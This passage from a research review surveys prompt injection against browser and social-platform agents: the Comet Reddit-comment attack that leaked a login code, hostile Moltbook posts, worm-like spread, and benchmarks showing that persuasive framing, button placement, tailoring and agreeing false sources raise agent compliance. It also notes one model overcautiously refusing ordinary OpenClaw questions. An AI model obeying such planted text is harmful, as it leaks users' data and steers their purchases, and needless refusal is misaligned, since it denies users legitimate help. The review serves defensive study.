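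The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 injections survived each conversion. If half were missing from the plain text, for example because they were in headers or comments, the success rate among those that reached a model would be about 8 percent instead of 3.9. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping a page in their benchmark only if its injection appeared in all four of the HTML, Markdown (a lightly formatted kind of plain text), accessibility tree and screenshot. If an injection was missing from any of these, they moved it elsewhere on the page and checked again. Their pages therefore can't show where people usually hide injections.

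A smaller experiment produced much higher rates. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built clean and injected versions of the same web pages, hiding the injections in eight different ways. They gave two models both the HTML and the visible text of each page. Llama 4 Scout followed 41 of 140 injections (29 percent) and Gemma 9B followed 22 (16 percent). All but two of the successful injections were in metadata tags, comments or transparent text. None succeeded in alt text, screen-reader labels, encoded attributes or blocks removed from display.

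Transparent text may have done well because software that collects a page's "visible" text often includes it, in which case the models received it twice. Verma and Yadav chose each page's hiding place at random, so their counts also depend on how often they used each place.

Their higher rates partly reflect a looser definition of success. They counted any sign that the planted instruction had influenced the summary. Their printed example told the model to write like a pirate, which a model can do while still summarising the page correctly. The 5,200-run test counted only cases in which the model followed the instruction instead of summarising the page.

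### Noticing an injection but following it anyway

In the 5,200-run test, the researchers also recorded whether a model pointed out the injection. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, did so in 25.1 percent of runs, compared with 4.8 percent for the small models. In six of the more than 800 runs with a warning, the model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German. A warning in an agent's answer therefore doesn't prove that the injection had no effect.

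Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap by testing recognition and behaviour separately. They drew most of their injections from live pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They asked fifteen models to classify a page as safe or hostile and, separately, to carry out a user's task on the same page. A second model judged whether the first had followed the injection during the task. Models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74 percent) the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it.

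Recognising an injection when asked about it doesn't seem to ensure that a model will ignore one during another task. The published accuracy and false-alarm rates imply that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each flagged about 97 or 98 percent of the hostile pages in Markdown form. Yet Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 percent of pages, while GPT-5.5 did so on 1.97 percent.

The judge counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone the injection requested, and the agents were told to finish the task without pausing for confirmation, so these percentages are not rates of actual harm. In a stricter test that counted only attacks that achieved their goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.05 percent of 1,024 tasks.

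In his trial, Saxton asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could write files and send email. In all three cases, the agent gave the correct price, listed the four surviving instructions as untrusted text and took no action on them. Saxton doesn't rely on that result, because the next page will use different wording. On his system, a separate program stops any agent that has read a web page from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of that run.

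## Hostile posts on social platforms that agents read

An attacker usually has to own or break into an ordinary website to plant text on it, but anyone with an account on a social platform can add text to a page that other people run and trust. A hostile post appears among legitimate ones and has the same markup.

Agents also use social platforms differently from other pages. Some check a feed on a schedule without a request from their users, so the attacker only has to wait. Some can post as well as read, so one agent's reply becomes part of the next agent's input.

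### A Reddit comment that could take over an account

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib (August 2025), described an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that started from a Reddit comment. The comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text from people until they click on it. In the demonstration, a user opened the Reddit thread and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page.

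Comet followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and used it to request a one-time login code. It then read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment. With both, the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account.

The thread was both the untrusted content and the way to send data out, two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive the stolen code. Chaikin and Sahib blame Comet's summary feature for passing part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's instructions.

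Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its account a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying the company had fixed the vulnerability. It also reports that in October Perplexity's security team described malicious prompt injection as an unsolved problem. Both statements could be true if Perplexity blocked the demonstrated attack but not its variants.

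Perplexity knew before it launched the Comet browser that a web page could make it leak email. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an April 2025 audit in which hostile pages got Comet to send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server.

Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own assistant, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. Its demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but Chaikin and Sahib do not report a success rate or any victims.

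### Moltbook, a forum for agents

In late January 2026, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where agents write the posts and comments and people are only supposed to watch. Researchers can download its posts, so it offers some evidence about social feeds, which the large web crawls mostly missed.

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an always-on assistant program that can read files, run commands on its owner's computer and install add-ons called skills. To join Moltbook, an agent installs a skill made up of instruction files and gets a key to the site's programming interface (API), which it uses to read and write posts.

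Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that these files encourage the agent to check in every 30 minutes. At each check-in, called a heartbeat, the agent downloads another file of instructions from Moltbook. By default it then fetches the 15 newest posts in its feed. An agent with access to its owner's files may therefore read strangers' text 48 times a day without anyone asking it to. Anyone who took over Moltbook's server could also change the instructions the agent downloads.

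People have more control over Moltbook than its description suggests. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind a claimed 1.5 million agents (Fortune, 2026). An owner can also tell an agent exactly what to post. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) argues that human control makes no difference to the threat, since a poisoned post can harm the agents that read it whether a person or an agent wrote it. Human control does make Moltbook weak evidence of how agents behave when left alone.

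### Three counts of hostile posts

Three teams counted hostile content on Moltbook in its first weeks. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) looked for posts with embedded instructions to the agents reading them. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched a longer run of data from the same collection project, covering 27,269 agents, for seven kinds of attack. 10a Labs collected its own data and looked for harmful content of any kind.

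| Study | Period in 2026 | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | 19,802 posts | Instructions to reading agents | 506 posts (2.6%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Text matching attack patterns | 15,915 instances (about 4%) |
| 10a Labs | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 41,793 posts (18.28%) |

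The last figure is the highest mainly because it covers much more than injections. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the posts. The model labelled 3.7 percent as toxic (insults and hate speech), 12.88 percent as manipulative (including flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric) and 1.48 percent, or 3,378 posts, as malicious (scams, credential theft and dangerous commands). A security specialist reviewed the malicious posts by hand, but 10a Labs warns that the manipulative category may include too much.

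10a Labs also reports 74 classes of malicious behaviour. It produced them by grouping posts with similar meanings, so many are closer to topics than to attack techniques. The largest group was a trading scam posted by two accounts, and the second largest was predictions of civilisation's collapse, also from two accounts. Other posts posed a more specific danger to agents. Some offered free access to a language model through a stranger's server, which would let the stranger read everything the agent sent. Others told agents to install skills from unknown addresses.

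The choice of sample can greatly affect counts of hostile posts. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to the same person posted an injection asking agents to upvote and follow them. Riegler and Gautam's data contains 60 posts that appear to come from this campaign, while 10a Labs counted 1,884. The same accounts also posted a slogan 5,295 times, including 4,999 times in a single minute. If 10a Labs' classifier marked all the posts from both campaigns as harmful, the two accounts posted 17 percent of the harmful posts in 10a Labs' study.

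The counts in the study by Zhang and colleagues depend just as much on definitions. They classed 61.5 percent of their attack instances as API injection, 31.9 percent as social engineering and 3.7 percent as prompt injection. API injection is text containing a ready-made command for Moltbook's programming interface, such as one that votes for the attacker's post. It is meant to make an agent that reads it act for a stranger, so much of it would also count as prompt injection under a broader definition. A separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, almost nine times the number classed as prompt injection. These attempts included familiar orders to ignore earlier instructions.

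The paper's percentages measure only how often people or agents posted each kind of attack. They can't show which kind worked better, so they don't support the abstract's claim that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection.

Treating the two categories separately also hides attacks that combine them. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that claimed to have an abusive owner and to be sharing his cryptocurrency key in revenge. The account's other threads contained injections telling agents to create a skill for transferring cryptocurrency without confirmation. Some agents recognised the trap and warned others in the comments. Zenity did not verify whether the attack ever succeeded.

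### Whether attacks drew more attention

Zhang and colleagues found that attack posts on Moltbook had an average score of 309.3, about six times the 51.3 for other posts. They conclude that the platform's ranking system amplified hostile content.

However, the scores are poor evidence of how much attention posts received. The paper quotes a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's vote counting and includes code for exploiting it with 50 simultaneous requests. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 upvotes, nearly 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. A few such scores can distort an average. If attack posts made up about 4 percent of all posts and included that one, it alone would contribute about 130 points to their average of 309.3.

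Attack posts also averaged 8.0 comments, compared with 3.8 for other posts. This smaller difference is probably a better guide, although spammers can automate comments too.

The paper also classifies how agents replied to attacks. In 7.5 percent of replies they warned about or reported the attack, in 4.9 percent they complied, and in 17.0 percent they discussed it as a philosophical idea. These figures describe only what agents wrote, so an agent could agree with a post and do nothing, or run a command without mentioning it.

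### Links that agents followed

Zenity's researchers tested whether agents would act on a post by publishing posts that linked to a page the researchers controlled. The page was harmless but recorded each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

The main difficulty was getting agents to see the posts. The same popular posts had stayed at the top of Moltbook's "hot" feed for weeks, and spam pushed new posts out of the latest 15 within minutes. The researchers' first post, which resembled an ordinary injection, received five upvotes, several comments and some visits to the page. When they tried to reuse it, Moltbook suspended the account for posting a duplicate. A modified version received no upvotes or comments.

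The researchers then built a small hostile environment by saving Moltbook's list of new posts, replacing one with their own, and making test agents fetch the altered list. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus. For each version of the post, the researchers recorded whether the agents ignored it, upvoted it, commented on it or followed the link.

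The agents largely ignored crude injections, and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts written as narratives worked better, such as one presented as the findings of an audit of a network of agents. Open questions and references to the agents' own settings also helped. Zenity doesn't give rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. The comparison comes only from the laboratory, and on the live site even the crude first post drew some visits.

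For the full campaign on Moltbook, the researchers created several accounts, generated many variations of the successful posts and upvoted them from their own accounts. One post received 35 upvotes, including 14 from the researchers. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 IP addresses in more than 70 countries.

### What a visit proves

IP addresses give only a rough count of agents. Several agents in one office may share an address, and one agent may use several in a week. Some visitors may have been people or web crawlers, since both can open links in public posts. Zenity refers to over 1,000 agents in its results but to hundreds in its conclusion.

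The visits are still good evidence that the text was delivered. With a few new accounts and some automation, the researchers got it to many machines around the world, and agents were probably running on a large share of them.

Zenity's live experiment on Moltbook tested only whether agents would open a link, so its results are weak evidence that an attacker could control those agents. Opening links is a normal part of reading a forum, and an owner who connects an agent to Moltbook might expect it to do so. An agent that opens a link may still refuse to reveal a password or run a program. Zenity argues that an attacker could have used the same method for far more harmful instructions, but the experiment did not test any.

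The experiment can't provide an attack success rate either, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts without following the link. It also had no benign control. The same link in a post that made no attempt at persuasion might have drawn as many visits.

### How an injection could spread between agents

During the campaign, Zenity saw other agents publish variations of its posts. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately by including a request to repeat the injection. An agent that follows the request publishes a copy, other agents read it, and some of them publish it again, so the attacker has to post only once.

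Whether such an injection keeps spreading depends on how many agents read each copy and how many of those repeat it. If *n* agents read each copy and a share *p* of them publish a new one, every copy produces an average of

*R* = *n* × *p*

further copies. Suppose 40 agents read each copy and 2 percent repeat it. Then *R* is 0.8, and the injection dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies, including the original. If 100 agents read each copy, *R* is 2, and the number of new copies doubles each round until few new readers remain or someone intervenes. An injection that fails on 98 percent of agents could therefore still spread widely on a busy feed.

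Moltbook would help an injection spread because agents check in regularly, which gives posts a steady supply of readers, and because an OpenClaw agent keeps a memory file that could carry hostile text from one session to the next. The spread would be slowed because new posts quickly drop out of view and the rule against duplicates makes exact copying risky, although an agent could get round that rule by rewording the text.

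It would be especially hard for an injection to spread through chains of replies. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8 percent of comments replied directly to a post and only 0.09 percent were two or more levels further down. An injection would probably have to spread through new posts instead.

Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, studied a related problem in the laboratory with agents running on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The agents prepared briefings using reports, some of which contained misleading claims. Of the downstream agents, 40.0 percent then claimed evidence they didn't have or exceeded their permissions, whether or not agents could publish their reports for others.

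This doesn't show that publishing is safe. In both versions, agents could also pass reports to one another privately, so misleading claims could spread without being published. The error rate was high to begin with, which would make any added effect harder to see.

Correcting the original report did not repair all the work based on it. When the correction also named the later reports that relied on the false claim, invalid decisions fell from 14.4 to 8.1 percent, and agents repaired 36 of 63 reports, compared with 16 of 63 when the correction did not name them. Agents still requested unapproved actions, but a separate program that checked permissions blocked all of them.

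Boots's experiment is about false claims that honest agents pass on, and the agents had no instructions to copy an injection. Boots cites *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 study by Lee and Tiwari, for malicious prompts that spread from one agent to another.

On a live platform, coordinated posting can look like a message spreading from agent to agent. Zhang and colleagues found the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 agent names, but they attribute it to a single operation. They found signs of coordination, such as similar names or simultaneous activity, among 13.7 percent of agents.

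The variations Zenity saw suggest that content can pass between agents in live use, but Zenity's account doesn't establish that each agent had read an earlier copy before posting its own, or that its owner hadn't told it to post. Researchers would need to show both to demonstrate spread.

### Moltbook after its sale to Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired both founders for its AI research division, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reported that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily.

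Moltbook was still operating on 1 October. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, found that the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000 were listed as verified and linked to a person. Neither number measures how many agents are active.

Exame's sample of 24,538 posts suggests that a few accounts now dominate Moltbook. The ten busiest wrote 52 percent of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6 percent when the site first attracted attention. Three of the accounts Exame examined posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post every half hour. Exame could not tell whether they had permission to exceed the limit.

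The topics also changed between the early period and June to September. Posts mentioning consciousness or existence fell from 5.4 to 1.1 percent of the sample, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 percent and those about security and permissions rose from 6.8 to 13.8 percent.

Exame sorted posts by keyword and did not count injections, so the injection rates from January and February may no longer hold. A new attacker would have to compete with accounts that publish hundreds of posts a day, but someone who took over one of those accounts would appear in the feed regularly. The change in topics could also help an attacker, since Zenity's test agents responded well to posts about their own configuration.

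## What makes an agent follow planted text

In Zenity's copy of the Moltbook feed, agents mostly ignored posts that read like ordinary injections and responded better to posts written as stories. This difference arises at the fourth step in the chain from post to harm, when the model has the hostile text in its context and chooses what to do next. Research suggests three reasons a model may follow that text: developers train models to carry out instructions, models judge who is speaking partly by how the text sounds, and the planted request may look like a useful part of the user's task.

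### Instructions and the model's guess about who is speaking

A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with another question, as if continuing a list. Developers therefore train it further to act on requests. They also label each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool, and teach the model to use a tool's output as information and never obey instructions in it. The hostile reply in the laptop thread has the tool label, so a model that relied on the labels would not obey it.

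Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only what the labels did. For a token *t* that produces the internal state *h*, they define

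Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*),

the probability, according to the classifier, that the model represents the token as the user's words.

They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 percent in the four models tested, whereas it should have dropped to almost zero if the models relied on the labels.

A second experiment linked this measure to behaviour. The researchers wrote 212 framings for a single command to send out a private file. Some framings claimed that the user was speaking. They placed the framed command in web pages and asked an agent to summarise the pages. They measured Userness only on the command, whose wording never changed, and before the model had written anything. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group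 with the highest.

This is good evidence that the model's guess about the speaker predicts whether it will comply, but weaker evidence that the guess causes compliance, since a framing could raise Userness and also make the command more convincing in some other way. The researchers did find the same relationship after controlling for the role each framing claimed. Their models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

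Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mostly by recognising wording that resembles attacks from their training, rather than by detecting that the text came from a web page. If so, a model can do very well on a fixed set of known attacks and still fail when people write new ones to target it.

### Persuasion in cloned websites

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied which wording and placement make agents follow injections in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They used clones of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, the food delivery service DoorDash and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and wrote three ordinary tasks for each. They planted injections in text that a stranger could plausibly edit, such as the location of a calendar event. Agents received each page as an accessibility tree.

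Each injection combined one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five known techniques for manipulating language models. It also contained a button or a link to an outside site, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked it. The 35 combinations and 18 tasks made 630 runs per model.

| Model | Clicked | Completed the ordinary task without an attack |
|---|---|---|
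| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

Agents clicked in 25 percent of runs (948 of 3,780). Llama's low click rate may be due to limited ability, since it completed few tasks even without an attack. In 639 runs, agents encountered the injection and then used up their limit of 35 steps, so an attack that failed to get a click could still keep the agent from finishing the user's task.

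Each persuasion principle appeared in the same number of runs, so success rates can be calculated from the published counts. Social proof, the claim that others have already done something, succeeded in 32 percent of its runs, and consistency, an appeal to act in line with an earlier commitment, in 31 percent. Authority, scarcity and reciprocity were all close to 24 percent, liking was at 21 percent, and unity, an appeal to a shared identity, was at 18 percent. The most effective principle varied by model, with social proof and consistency working best on GPT-5 and authority on DeepSeek-R1.

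The order to ignore earlier instructions was the weakest manipulation technique, at 15 percent, followed by role-play at 20 percent. Planted reasoning steps, repeated examples of compliance and a fixed closing passage designed to confuse models all reached about 30 percent. Direct attempts to replace the task were by far the most common type in the Common Crawl census, so models may be best at resisting much of what people have planted on the open web. But every injection in TRAP used some form of persuasion, so the results can't show how often agents would have clicked a plain button in the same place.

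Small changes to the interface often made more difference than the choice of persuasion principle. Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successes, but each task had only buttons or only links, so some of that gap could come from the tasks. Korgul and colleagues therefore tested the same 35 injections as both buttons and links on one email task. The button versions succeeded 46 percent of the time against each of GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 66 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The link versions succeeded 6 percent of the time against each of the first two models and 9 percent against Gemini.

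Placement mattered just as much. On the LinkedIn clone, a user asked where a job candidate had permission to work, which people usually state in the About section of their profile. An injection in that section succeeded 52 percent of the time against three open models, and 59 percent when the user told the agent to look there. An injection in a random post in the main feed succeeded 4 percent of the time, or 1 percent with the more specific request, even though agents had to go through the feed to reach the profile. An attacker who can post anywhere on a social platform may achieve little unless the text appears where the agent looks for the answer.

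The researchers also tailored injections by changing up to a fifth of the wording to refer to the task. For example, an injection that had mentioned "the content" instead referred to details of the event the user had asked about. Tailoring raised the number of successful injections from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on a food delivery task. It made little difference against GPT-5, where successes rose from one to two on the calendar task and stayed at zero on the food delivery task.

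Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39.1 percent of the time. Korgul and colleagues infer that attackers can develop injections against the strongest model and expect them to work on weaker ones. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5 failed on far fewer attacks. The two models failed on 71 of the same attacks, which is 89 percent of GPT-5's 80 failures but only 26 percent of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Still, that overlap is about twice the 35 or so expected if the two models' failures were unrelated.

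A click lets the attacker control what the agent reads next, but nothing has been stolen or bought yet. In the laptop thread, a TRAP-style reply might claim that most other shoppers had already followed a link and confirmed their details to see the full comparison. The attack would count as successful if the agent opened the link, even if it closed the page at once.

### How close the attacker's goal is to the user's

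Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, counted completed actions in an online shop. Their benchmark, StakeBench, has 22 attack templates, each adapted to 12 product categories. Nine templates alter the user's own request, and the other 13 are indirect injections in, for example, reviews and product descriptions. The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times, for a total of 3,168 runs.

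The indirect attacks succeeded in 41.67 to 68.59 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one in BrowserUse. A rate measured for a model in one agent therefore may not apply to the same model in another agent.

GPT-5 followed 13 percent of TRAP's injections but 42 to 53 percent of StakeBench's. The two benchmarks use different agents, tasks and definitions of success. Still, a likely reason for much of the gap is that TRAP's injections direct the agent away from the site, while many of StakeBench's direct it to do something shoppers do anyway. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the requested action in one injection.

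| What the attacker wanted | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a product in the category the user wanted | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| Purchase of a product in another category | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.56% | 27.78% |

An injection that failed could still disrupt the user's task. NanoBrowser strayed from the task in 48.61 percent of runs when the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, compared with 8.33 percent when the attacker wanted it to buy a similar product. The most successful attacks may thus be the hardest to notice, because a shopper who asked for headphones and received headphones has little reason to suspect that a reviewer chose them.

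The researchers also started BrowserUse at different points in the same shopping task. The attack succeeded in 70.8 percent of runs when the agent started from the shop's home page and in 97.2 percent when it started at the injected text. Their inspection of the runs suggests that agents starting from the home page often failed before they reached the injection. If the agents that reached it were as susceptible as those that started there, about 73 percent of the home-page runs got that far (70.8 divided by 97.2). An agent that navigates better would reach the injection more often, which alone could raise the attack's success rate.

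StakeBench also records whom each attack would harm. Attacks on sellers, such as damaging a competitor's reputation, succeeded in 57 to 60 percent of runs and disrupted the user's task in 35 to 39 percent. Attacks on users succeeded in about 50 percent of runs but disrupted the task in fewer than 19 percent. Wang and colleagues report that nearly every successful attack also harms the platform. This is largely a result of their labeling, which assigned at least one kind of platform harm to every template aimed at a user or seller.

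Going by StakeBench's results, a reply in the laptop thread that promotes a different laptop is much more likely to succeed than one that asks the agent to forward emails, because it is closer to what the user asked for. The user may still get a decent laptop, and the attack would mainly hurt the makers and shops whose products deserved the recommendation.

### Changing the result without replacing the task

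Task tampering keeps the attack even closer to the agent's own task, because the attacker corrupts a decision within that task instead of adding a new one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The marketplace's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. An agent that pays the higher amount has still followed its instruction to resolve the dispute.

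The Amazon team counts planted content as an injection if it tries to influence a decision its source has no authority over, however it is worded. The team built 90 cases, each set in a simulated office, software project or marketplace. In each case, the user states in the request which source settles the question. Each case has one harmful result and up to six kinds of planted text designed to cause it, each by targeting a different belief.

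Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best-liked laptop in the thread that costs less than £900 on its maker's website. The correct answer is a rival laptop that costs £880 there, and the attacker wants the agent to rule it out. The table below pairs each kind of influence with a reply that might make the agent do so. The success rates are averages over five models in the Amazon team's own cases.

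| Belief the reply targets | What the reply conveys | No defence | Removal defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should leave the rival out | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for choosing | Only laptops with a three-year warranty qualify | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | Anyone who orders the rival will wait months | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The rival is no longer on sale | 19.0% | 3.9% |
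| The meaning of what it sees | The maker's £880 leaves out tax | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The rival now costs £950 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The removal defence, part of a system called DRIFT, uses a language model to find and delete instructions in tool output that conflict with the user's request. It works well against text that tells the agent what to do, but less well against a planted sentence about tax or a price, which looks like ordinary data. In tests with two of the models, it completely removed 78 to 85 percent of the attacks on the goal but only 26 to 34 percent of those on facts or their meaning. The gap remained after the researchers rewrote the attacks to be harder to detect, so it doesn't seem to depend on the original wording.

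Defences that check actions can miss attacks that misuse a permitted action. Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls allowed by a policy written for the task, reduced the average attack success rate only from 17.0 to 15.4 percent. In a refund dispute, issuing a refund is permitted, and the policy often can't specify the correct amount in advance because the agent has to look it up. CaMeL, a stricter system, required important values to come from trusted fields. It cut the attack success rate to 1.3 percent, but agents using it completed only 13.3 percent of their tasks when there was no attack.

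Zhang and colleagues matched each attack to a task where the agent faces the decision the attacker hoped to influence, so these rates apply to that situation. A real attacker would have to guess what users will ask. The user's request also told the agent which source to trust, which probably made the attacks easier to resist than they would be after a vague request, such as one to find a good laptop.

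### Providers that recruit the agent

A seller can also plant text to influence how agents present its product. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* tests this with assistants that know something about their users and offer advice without waiting for a precise request. The attacker controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. It can still instruct the agent to keep the product in focus, relate it to whatever the user needs and offer help with the next step, because the agent supplies the personal details.

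The study used GPT-5 as the assistant and six models, either GPT-5 or others, as the users. Each user chose from three products whose factual descriptions stayed the same. The researchers compared the planted provider text with a neutral version, which served as a benign control.

| Simulated environment | Accepted the product, neutral text | Accepted the product, planted text |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
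| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

In PARE, the assistant has to look up the user's notes. It almost never connected them to the provider's product with neutral text, but nearly always did with the planted text. Much of the 77-point gain may therefore reflect the difference between personalised and generic advice. The gain was smaller (34 points) in ProPerSim, where the assistant receives the user's history automatically.

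A separate test in PARE, with GPT-5 playing both assistant and user, supports this by measuring what each part of the planted text added. An instruction to promote the product raised acceptance from 11.8 to 43.8 percent, and adding an instruction to relate the product to the user's needs raised acceptance to 79.9 percent. Offers of further help did not increase acceptance without that personal connection. The simulated users rejected every replayed proposal whose details didn't match their requirements, however long the text was.

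The promoted product always met the user's core requirements, so the study shows how a provider can get its product chosen over other plausible options, but not that it can sell people something they can't use. Real people may also be harder or easier to persuade than models. In the laptop thread, the laptop's maker could post the hostile reply and instruct agents to relate the laptop to what they know about their users. An agent that knows its user travels often would then emphasize the laptop's low weight, without the maker ever learning about the travel.

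### False recommendations without instructions

Planted text can also influence an agent by serving as evidence. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) call it endorsement corruption when an agent turns manipulated search results into advice that its user is likely to trust. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program between the agent and the search engine replaced some real results with false pages that promoted a chosen product or service.

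Across 13 models, the share of attacks that produced the false recommendation ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The averages by method differed even more.

| Method | Results replaced | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 0.3% |
| Misleading search summary | 1 | 1.2% |
| Hidden false evidence | 1 | 2.4% |
| Page imitating an institution | 1 | 14.2% |
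| Several sources that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% |
| False authority, plus pages that cite it | 3 | 37.2% |

The last two methods had an advantage because they used three false pages instead of one, so the full table isn't a fair comparison of instructions and evidence. The two hidden methods can be compared fairly because they used the same page and hiding places. On Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction succeeded 2.3 percent of the time and the hidden evidence 18.2 percent. For most other models, both rates were close to zero.

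Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more often when different false sources agreed. The success rate was 39 percent with one source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating one source added almost nothing, and the false pages' rank in the results made no significant difference. In the laptop thread, three accounts that describe different good experiences with the attacker's machine could therefore be more effective than one account posting the same praise three times.

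Even when a false authority and its supporting pages did not produce a clear recommendation, 15.0 percent of answers moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the false pages, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. This could have biased the results, but a second model agreed with its grades on a sample.

Stronger resistance can also make an agent less useful. In an additional test, agents recommended add-on skills for OpenClaw and similar assistants. Given three false sources for an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in 17 of 18 cases, GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But on ten related OpenClaw questions with no false pages, Claude never gave a useful answer, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of installing a skill for it. Chen and colleagues assumed throughout that the attacker had already got the pages into the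 search results, so these figures don't account for how hard that is.

### Whether a false recommendation counts as injection

Chen and colleagues treat corrupted endorsement as a separate failure from prompt injection, since an agent can reject every planted instruction and still repeat a planted falsehood. Such an agent has trusted a bad source rather than confused a stranger with its user. A person who read the same false reviews might make the same mistake.

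Under the Amazon team's authority test, text is instead an injection if it tries to settle a question outside its source's authority. If the user says that the maker's website settles the price, a forum reply that gives a false price is an injection, even though it contains no instruction. If the user asks only what owners think of their laptops, each poster is the proper source for that poster's opinion. A false account of owning the laptop is then misinformation, and the agent needs independent evidence to detect it.

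Most requests fall between these cases. Someone who asks for the best laptop hasn't said who gets to decide what is best, so it's unclear how the authority test applies. Researchers can reasonably call the false praise a poisoned post, because someone wrote it to steer agents, and reserve "injection" for text meant to direct the agent or override a source the user chose. They still need to test for both. If a test measures only obedience, an agent that ignores every planted order will get a perfect score even if it recommends the attacker's laptop because three invented owners praised it.

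## Building simulated hostile websites

To test agents for obedience and misplaced trust, researchers need a hostile environment, which is an artificial set of pages, posts or tool outputs, some containing injections. They rarely use live websites, because an agent that follows an injection there could harm real people and because the sites keep changing. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents 153 offline copies of real websites, reports that bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the tasks in one live-web benchmark and that changes to the sites had made 22 percent of the tasks in another benchmark out of date.

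### The parts of a test environment

To put the laptop thread into a hostile environment, a tester needs:

- *A user task*, such as finding the best-liked laptop in the thread that costs less than £900.
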